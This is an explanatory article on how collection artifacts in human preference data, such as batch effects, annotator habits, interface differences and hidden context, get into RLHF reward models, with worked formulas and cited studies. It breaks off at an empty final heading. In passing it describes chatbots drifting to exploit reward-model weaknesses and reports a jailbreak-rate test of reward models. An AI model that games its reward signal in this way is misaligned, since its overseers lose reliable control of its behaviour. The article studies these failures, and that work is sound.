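# Collection artifacts in human preference data and how reward models learn them

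## What is a collection artifact in preference data?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human choices. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

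A collection artifact is a pattern in the recorded choices that helps predict which answer people marked, but comes from how the data was collected and doesn't reflect what people want. Rounds of collection differ in their annotators (the people who choose), the screen they work on, the prompts, the models that write the answers and the date. Any of these differences can leave such a pattern. A reward model can still learn it, and the chatbot then learns it from the reward model.

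Outsiders have seldom been able to check for this. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) noted in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that finished chatbots got heavy scrutiny, while developers rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Open reward models now exist, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

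### From one choice to a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with the textbook, takes its running example from the PRISM dataset. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) contains human judgments of answers from 21 language models. In the example, a user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording the user's choice make up one preference pair.

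GPT-4's answer may have won because it was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018, or because it was longer, more cautious or written in full sentences. The label shows only that it won, so a single pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That takes many pairs in which correctness, length and caution vary independently.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that puts out a single number. To connect that number to human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$, a rejected answer $y_r$ and a score $r$:

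$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and 3 means a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, one that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

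Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. It is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at 0, and about 3.05 at −3. The loss depends only on the margin, whatever property of the answers produced it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest kind of reward model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting this model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If the more cautious answer tends to win, caution can get a positive weight, whether or not any annotator cared about it.

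Developers put the finished score to work in several ways. In best-of-N selection the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. A close relative, rejection sampling, goes one step further and trains the chatbot on the winning answers. In reinforcement learning proper, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, over and over. The usual objective is

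$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the version it started from, and the second term is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from that version. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chatbot may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. A score that is slightly too generous to cautious answers thus does more damage here than in best-of-N, since training can push the chatbot towards caution on every prompt. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. It rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so an artifact in the pairs has an even shorter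 way to go.

The pipeline is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training language models, runs reinforcement learning against a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collects no new human labels. Such reuse is common because good human data are expensive. An artifact in one reward model can therefore reach chatbots whose developers never saw the data it came from.

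### Where the conditions of collection enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the outcome of three random draws. First comes a prompt $x$, then two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ to it, then a label $\ell$ for the better one:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot \Pr(\ell \mid y_A, y_B, x)$$

The prompt source determines the first factor, but annotators often write the prompts themselves, so a new annotator pool can change the first factor as well as the last.

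The second factor depends on which models write the answers and how developers sample from them. Movva and colleagues compared the PRISM dataset with Community Alignment, a later dataset whose annotators got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM samples answers independently from 21 models, at a setting that makes their output more random, while Community Alignment asks one model for four answers that express diverse values. In PRISM, the two answers tend to differ in style, in tone and in whether the model engages with a subject like abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, for instance in whether they bring up environmental issues. Annotators can express a preference only about something that varies between the answers, so when both answers refuse a request, their choice can't show whether they prefer a refusal.

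The annotator pool and the interface mainly affect the third factor. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that has no middle. An annotator who sees no difference between two answers can record a tie on the five-point scale but has to pick one on the eight-point scale. Researchers have not studied in depth how such small changes affect people's choices. The interface can also affect the first factor. When annotators judge every turn of a conversation, the answer they choose at one turn normally becomes part of the prompt for the next.

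The collection date affects every part of a preference dataset. Developers prefer to collect judgments of answers from their current family of models, so the answers being compared change with each new version. The annotators and the topics people ask about also change over time. Even the correct label can change. In 2017, "Jacob Zuma" would have been the correct answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?"

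### Batch effects, confounding and shortcuts

A batch is a part of the data collected under the same conditions: one annotator pool, interface, prompt source, set of answer-writing models or period. (In machine learning, "batch" also means the small group of examples that an algorithm processes at each training step.) Each batch has its own version of the three factors. A batch effect is a difference between batches caused by how they were collected rather than by the thing being measured. In preference data, such a difference is a collection artifact, and so is any resulting pattern that predicts the label without reflecting what people want.

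The most direct kind of artifact comes from the third factor, when the same two answers to the same prompt would get different labels in different batches. The first two factors can also create artifacts, because they determine which features coincide with winning. Suppose one batch always compares GPT-4 with Flan-T5-XXL. GPT-4 usually wins because it is more often right, so the cautious advice it closes with also appears more often in winning answers. That link between cautious advice and winning is an artifact even if every label is sound.

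Confounding means that two causes vary together, so their effects can't be told apart. Buying data routinely produces it. Lambert reports that vendors deliver data in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, with the first weeks spent on further calibration. If the fifth week brings both a new version of the model and revised instructions for the annotators, a shift in the labels could come from either. Confounding is complete when the two causes never vary separately, and no amount of such data alone can then separate their effects.

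*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes a case close to a collection artifact. Its reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from Community Alignment participants with at most a secondary education. This group did not differ from the others in its English or its topics, but almost all of its members came from a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's makers had added to reach less educated people. Either education or recruitment wave could therefore explain the drop.

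A shortcut is a feature that predicts labels in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing on images that broke the pattern, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Tests on images with the original layout could not have revealed this, since position and shape predicted the same label in every image. Reward models face the same difficulty because developers often test them on a random slice of the dataset they trained on. That slice contains the same batches in the same proportions, so a shortcut that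 works in training also works in the test.

### Noise, disagreement and artifacts

In the data, two other things look much like artifacts. One is mostly harmless, and the other is part of what RLHF is meant to capture. Suppose a café chain wants to know whether customers prefer its dark or light roast, so it puts a tasting table in each branch.

If 60 in 100 tasters prefer the dark roast but one in ten ticks the wrong box at random, it will get about 58 votes. This random label noise pulls the result towards an even split but does not change the winner, and the result varies less with more tasters.

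Customers also differ in their preferences. At the station, 80 in 100 commuters choose the dark roast, compared with 40 in 100 students near the university. Both figures are true, so the chain would be wrong to treat the gap as an error. An average of 60 would describe neither group well.

At a third branch the dark roast wins by 75 to 25, but the staff there brew it fresh every half hour and leave the light roast on a hot plate all morning. This result is an artifact, and adding a thousand more tasters would only measure it more precisely.

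In the data, the third branch looks just like the station. To tell them apart, someone has to have the same customers taste under different conditions, either by serving fresh light roast at the third branch or by sending some of its customers to taste at the station. A real preference would persist under the new conditions, while one caused by the hot plate would disappear.

Standard reward modelling does not make these distinctions. It assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all annotators share one underlying preference, and it treats any departure from that preference as noise. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work out when this is safe. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions may change what annotators reward. They have not yet tested this, but their reasoning applies to any labelling condition. If the influences on different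 annotators are independent and centred on a stable preference, averaging over many labels weakens them. If a lasting condition biases judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias, even when the annotators work independently. Checking agreement among annotators who share the condition does not help either, because they may all lean the same way.

Breaking the link after the data has been collected requires knowing who labelled what, and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk find that available datasets typically include the prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps. Annotator identities are included less reliably, and information on workload, breaks or earlier tasks is usually missing.

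Whether a difference is real or an artifact also depends on whom the chatbot is for. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while annotators in the PRISM dataset and in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, rate them lower. The Reddit preference is worth learning for a chatbot that serves Reddit, but it is a peculiarity of one source if a developer pools all three to train an assistant for everybody. Liu and colleagues consider the central statistical problem to be deciding, before fitting a richer model, whether the target is an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each individual's preference.

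### Why genomics and hospital imaging

Genomics and hospital imaging have dealt with batch effects for much longer, also because they pool data from many sites. *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data* explains that gene measurements accumulate across laboratories, platforms and time points, and that researchers must combine them to compare results across studies. According to *Revisiting batch effect correction*, identical blood samples can yield substantially different measurements when laboratories analyse them in separate batches. The difference must come from the processing, since the blood is the same.

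In hospital imaging, the counterpart of the batch is the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. A reward model that recognised the source of a preference pair from the wording of the answers, and scored them accordingly, would behave similarly. However, a gene reading or a scan belongs to a single sample, whereas a preference label belongs to a comparison of two answers. A constant that raises every score in a batch therefore cancels out of the margin between the two answers, which affects how far the methods carry over to preference data.

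## How can a difference between batches get into a reward model?

A batch can affect a reward model only through something that differs between the two answers in a pair, because whatever the answers share drops out of the margin. To see why, split the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in batch $b$ into three parts:

$$r_b(x,y) = s(x,y) + a(x) + k_b$$

The part $s$ depends on the answer. The part $a$ depends on the prompt alone, as when easy questions get higher scores all round. The constant $k_b$ belongs to the batch and might reflect how generous its annotators are. The margin between the chosen and the rejected answer is then

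$$r_b(x,y_c) - r_b(x,y_r) = s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)$$

Both $a$ and $k_b$ cancel out of the margin, and the loss depends only on the margin, so neither affects the loss. For a pair with margin $m$, each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with equal force, $1-\sigma(m)$. On a shared term, the two pushes add up to zero. Pairwise training therefore neither favors nor penalizes a shared term, and it doesn't remove one either. The term's final value depends on the starting weights and the rest of the training.

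The cancellation carries over to the chatbot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name, contains a proof for rankings of any number of answers and for the penalised objective that developers use in reinforcement learning. The chatbot that maximises that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

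Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies each answer's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A batch of generous annotators is therefore harmless as long as the same people judge both answers. This also limits what ComBat, a genomics method that removes batch offsets, can do for preference data.

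However, prompts and batches seldom act by plain addition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. There the prompt changes how much a difference between two answers is worth, and a batch can do the same. If batch $b$ gives its own weight $w_b$ to some feature $\phi$ of the answers, such as length, the margin becomes

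$$s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r) + w_b\,\big[\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)\big]$$

and the last term does not cancel.

### Features that accompany the winning answer

An artifact can also arise within a single batch. If one model's responses are usually preferred, the reward model can learn to reward any of that model's habits, as happened with GPT-4's cautious advice in the earlier example.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out a case in which the effect is exact. Suppose a developer makes preference pairs with two generators, a "good" one that supplies every winner and a "bad" one that supplies every loser, each writing independently of the other once the prompt is given. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the data perfectly, with the score

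$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances that the good and the bad generator would write this answer. The reward model has become a detector of authorship, and quality counts only as far as it helps to tell the two generators apart. Say the good generator ends 30% of its answers with "I hope this helps" and the bad one 10%, and that they are otherwise identical. An answer with the phrase then scores $\log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10$ and one without it scores $\log(0.70/0.90) = -0.25$. The margin of 1.35 means a 79% chance of winning for a phrase that nobody asked for.

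Most human data are less extreme because the stronger model sometimes loses, but the order of the answers on the screen can have a similar effect. If annotators tend to prefer the left-hand answer and one model always appears on the left, the reward model learns to score that model's style higher. If the order is random, the annotators' bias adds noise but doesn't consistently favor either model.

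A reward model can also give the wrong weight to a feature that people do care about when that feature is correlated with another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and instruction-following. They replaced the labels with a known rule, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. In their simplified version of the problem, only about 14% of training pairs were of this kind at a correlation of 0.9, compared with half at 0, so the model has few examples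 to learn the features' relative weight from. The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63.

How much a reward model relies on surface wording also depends on its design. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the usual design, which has a separate scoring layer, with the implicit reward that direct preference optimization derives from a chatbot's own word probabilities. They trained both kinds from the same six language models. The implicit ones relied more on an answer's exact words and did worse when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code. A stock phrase that happens to appear in preferred answers should therefore be a bigger problem for developers who skip the separate reward model.

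### Two batches that disagree about length

The labels themselves can depend on the batch. In this invented example, the same kinds of people compare the same kinds of answers and prompts in both batches, and only the interface differs. People might have to scroll through long answers in batch A but not in batch B.

| | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | −0.41 |
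| Batch B | 3,000 | 2,100 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Pooled | 4,000 | 2,500 | 62.5% | 0.51 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of wins divided by the share of losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the margin, which is the number of points a reward model should add to an answer for being the longer one. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs, with no input that identifies the batch, learns a margin of 0.51, which has the wrong sign for batch A and is too small for batch B.

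The value of 0.51 depends on how many pairs the developer happened to buy from each source. With 3,000 pairs from A and 1,000 from B, the longer answer would win 47.5% of the pooled comparisons, the log-odds would be −0.10, and the reward model would slightly prefer short answers. The developer can't tell from the labels which interface more accurately reflects what people want.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

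Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The interface in the example is hidden context, and so are the annotator's identity, the date and the instructions. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against all the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

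$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ when all the hidden conditions are thrown together. The reason is fairly simple. At the point where the loss is smallest, and leaving aside any extra penalty on large scores, each answer's predicted wins against the others add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

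An answer with more wins in total must therefore have a higher score. The length example has only two kinds of answer, so the kind with the higher pooled win rate gets the higher score.

In a three-answer example from the paper's proofs, answer $a$ is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer $b$ is worth 3 points to 90% of people and 1 point to the other 10%, all of whom value $a$ at nothing. Answer $c$ is worth 2 points to everybody. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. 60% of people prefer $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, and 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the Borda counts are 0.57 for $a$, 0.60 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$. The reward model ranks $b$ first, although $a$ has the highest average value and a majority against each rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes this as favouring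 breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often. Real datasets contain a sparse and uneven selection of pairs, so reward models only approximate the Borda count. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit to the preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled. For the three answers above, if the dataset contains no comparisons of $b$ with $c$, the best fit puts $a$ first, 0.41 points above both. Two batches with identical annotators and screens could therefore produce different rankings just because the answers were paired differently.

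More labels of the same kind would not recover the average value. If people split evenly between two answers, the labels would look the same whether those who prefer the first care three times as much as those who prefer the second, or the other way round. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does agree with average value if the hidden variable adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer. An interface that penalises length breaks this condition because it affects long answers differently from short ones.

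### A reward model that gives a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context. In distributional preference learning, the reward model assigns each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

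where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical one, spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. If people under different hidden conditions disagree about an answer, training can account for this by widening its range. The share of all variation in scores that the text explains, $r^2$, then serves as an indicator for the whole dataset, and a low value points to hidden context.

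The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, where annotators picked the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. They fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. They tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Each prompt came with one safe and one rule-breaking answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the rule-breaking answer higher.

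| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on mixed labels fell between the two single-purpose models. It kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the rule-breaking answer higher a quarter of the time. As intended, the indicator $r^2$ was lowest for the mixed labels. In the version with a mean and a deviation, it was 0.89 for the helpful labels, 0.77 for the harmless ones and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

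The "cautious" rows rank answers by the bottom 1% of their score range, which counts against answers that the two kinds of label disagree about. The improvement comes from this ranking, because both new models did worse than the standard one when answers were ranked by average score. In the best case, failures fell from 47 to 25 out of 187. These figures describe a reward model's choices between ready-made answers, and the experiment did not train a chatbot. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice turns into a vote. Either could produce a wide range of scores, so the range alone doesn't show the cause.

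### When the prompt gives the batch away

To get these results, Siththaranjan and colleagues first had to hide the context. In the original HH-RLHF, the helpful part consists mostly of harmless questions and requests, while in the harmless part people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on the combined data learned to score each type of prompt by the matching standard. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators when the dataset was made.

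A developer would arguably want a reward model to infer the standard from the prompt in HH-RLHF, but not in the length example. Suppose that all the prompts in batch A are about programming and all those in batch B are about cooking, while the preferences still differ only because of a scroll bar in the interface. Instead of a single value of 0.51 for length, a flexible reward model can now learn −0.41 for programming and 0.85 for cooking. Training encourages this because it lowers the average loss from 0.662 to 0.626. The share of pairs that the model gets right also rises, from 62.5% to 67.5%. The chatbot then learns to give short answers about programming and long ones about cooking.

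A reward model can learn the difference even from an imperfect clue to the batch. If 90% of the prompts of some type came from batch A, the longer answer wins 43% of those comparisons, and the reward model learns a margin of −0.28 for that type. The answers can also reveal the batch, for instance when a certain model wrote answers for only one batch.

When a reward model learns a difference between batches, its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same batches can improve even as it gets worse at applying the labelling standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with the relabelled HH-RLHF data, using training sets of 30,000 pairs. They gave their reward models the labelling standard as an input and varied how often it matched the prompt type, from half the time, where the two are unrelated, to always, as in the original dataset. As matches became more frequent, the simplest model's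 accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matching pairs, the kind in the usual test, but fell from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched pairs, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness.

The mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5 and the matching ones from people, so a gap between the two kinds of pair could partly reflect who labelled them. But the gap was only 0.9 points when standard and prompt type were unrelated. The researchers also tried two more elaborate model architectures, one of which discourages the model from encoding the prompt type. Both did better on mismatched pairs when the training data included some. When it included none, so that standard and prompt type were completely confounded, all three architectures stayed just below 55%.

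### Unequal noise

Random label noise, mostly harmless within one comparison, can do more damage across batches, because it changes the size of the margins. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two simple models of a careless annotator. In one, the annotator's effort $\theta$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the true margin:

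$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

At half effort, a true margin of 2 looks like a margin of 1, and the better answer wins 73% of the time instead of 88%. In the other model, the annotator judges properly in a share $\theta$ of cases and guesses in the rest. Guessing shrinks large margins the most. With 30% guessing, a true margin of 2 shrinks to about 1.2 and a true margin of 5 to 1.7. No margin can appear larger than 1.73, because even the best answer loses half of the guesses.

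This becomes a problem when careful and careless batches cover different things. Suppose correctness and politeness are each worth 2 points to people. A careful batch contains the pairs that differ in correctness, and a batch at half effort contains the pairs that differ in politeness. The reward model learns 2 points for correctness and 1 for politeness, so it still scores the preferred answer higher in every pair within each batch. But between a correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one, people would be evenly split, while the model predicts that the correct one wins 73% of the time.

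Noise also affects how much reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, because it shrinks the reward margin between answers. In the formula for the best chatbot, the odds between two answers depend on the margin divided by the penalty strength $\tau$, so halving a margin has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the carelessly labeled batch has a distinct kind of prompt, the chatbot will change less on prompts of that kind.

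### Ratings by different people

All of this assumes that one person compared the two answers. Many datasets instead contain ratings of single answers, or thumbs up and thumbs down, which developers then turn into pairs. If annotator $j$ rates answers with a personal severity $v_j$, the difference between two ratings is

$$\big[q(y_1) - v_j\big] - \big[q(y_2) - v_k\big] = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + (v_k - v_j)$$

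where $q$ is the quality that an average annotator would see. When the same person rates both answers, the severities cancel. When two people do, the difference between them enters the label. Suppose severity varies between annotators with a standard deviation of half a point, in the usual bell shape. An answer that is 0.4 points better then loses about 29% of the time for that reason alone. A thumbs up poses the same problem, because it records only that an answer cleared one person's bar.

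In HelpSteer, a dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, a single annotator rated each answer independently of the others, according to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026). If developers assign annotators at random, differences in strictness act as noise and average out over many pairs. They become an artifact when strictness correlates with a feature of the answers. For example, if a strict team joins in the week when a new model starts writing answers, pairs of new and old answers will make the new model look worse than it is, and the reward model will learn to score its style lower.

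### Scores across prompts

Pairwise training doesn't determine the constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt. This constant has no effect when scores are used only to choose between answers to the same prompt. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of all answers to thousands of prompts, and then the constant matters. If prompts that resemble batch B happen to get an extra 0.5 points and the cutoff is 2, an answer that would otherwise score 1.6 passes on those prompts and fails on the others.

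Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtracting each prompt's average score before filtering 1,512 HelpSteer answers down to 454. They estimated each prompt's average from twelve separately generated answers. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the answers to each prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models in their main comparison. Selection by unadjusted scores had given averages of 3.20 to 3.33, and random selection would have given 2.83.

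Three of the six models had learned only from pairs, which don't determine the constant, yet they still lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. The constant evidently contained real information about which prompts had received good answers. It may also contain batch differences, but the experiment could not separate the two. Accuracy on pairs doesn't help to judge this either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The larger models trained without it were slightly more accurate on pairs (76.1% against 75.3%), but they selected answers that were 0.12 points less helpful.

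Another way to determine the constant is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. The prompt terms no longer cancel in these pairs, so the labels carry information about the difference between those terms. Each annotator's severity still cancels, because one person judges both answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a different, theoretical argument for such comparisons, which is that the answers tend to differ more in quality, so the labels should be more accurate.

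## Do the people who label, and the time when they label, leave a mark?

A reward model that has learned the habits of particular annotators should do worse on annotators it has never seen. OpenAI tested this on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which it hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

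That gap is small, especially since the annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But all five groups came from one team, which OpenAI had selected with a screening test and given the same instructions. A habit shared by the whole team would help the reward model as much on the fifth group as on the other four, so comparing the groups can reveal individual quirks but not shared ones. OpenAI also hired a separate set of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and they too clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. However, they were judging the finished model, and its lead over GPT-3 was so large that a moderate artifact in the reward model is unlikely to have reversed it.

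*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that labelled its training data, because training rewards the model for exploiting peculiarities of the labelling process.

Effects were larger in datasets whose annotators wrote the text themselves. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions and sentence pairs used to test language understanding. Adding the annotator's ID to the input raised accuracy on all three, for example from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Models could also often recognise the most productive annotators from the text alone. On OpenBookQA questions by annotators missing from the training data, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

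Those questions might have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of a productive annotator's questions into the training set. On OpenBookQA and a second dataset, accuracy on the rest of that annotator's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests the model had needed to learn the annotator's style. The change was marginal on the third dataset, which was by far the largest.

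Preference annotators mostly choose between answers, but they often also write the prompts, so a prompt can reveal who wrote it. This matters more when a few people supply most of the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an average of about 1,470 each. The median annotator in the PRISM dataset made 19 comparisons. HH-RLHF doesn't record who made which comparison, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test on it.

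### Country, education and politics

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, with four answers to choose from. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed. One might appeal to tradition and another to secular reasoning, with the third in between. In all five countries the typical person was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each end. A person's country is therefore a poor guide to their preferences. Language could explain part of the differences between national averages, because participants read the answers in their own language.

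The same researchers then collected Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in these countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so differences in their labels can't come from differences in what they saw. The differences could still have several causes, because hourly pay ranged from $28 to $90 depending on the annotator's country and education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that education is also confounded with the recruitment wave.

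Tasks in which people label single texts give more direct evidence on education and politics. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed who labels tweets as sexist. For annotators from Africa, the odds of doing so were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. Annotators with a bachelor's degree did not differ significantly from those with a master's, nor did men from women. Overall, the content of the tweet mattered more than who labelled it.

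*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers posts about US elections. The largest demographic effect it reports is that of political ideology on whether people labelled a post as speculation, with an association of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The significant associations for education were between about 0.07 and 0.13.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. More educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ratings on average, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. These and other traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% counting combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

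The effect on preference pairs is probably smaller still, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when the same person compares two answers. The remaining effect would come from traits that change how much weight a rater gives to a certain kind of content. Li and colleagues found such effects, which they describe as small. For example, political affiliation changed how strongly harm to children raised a rating.

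### Do the labels record preferences at all?

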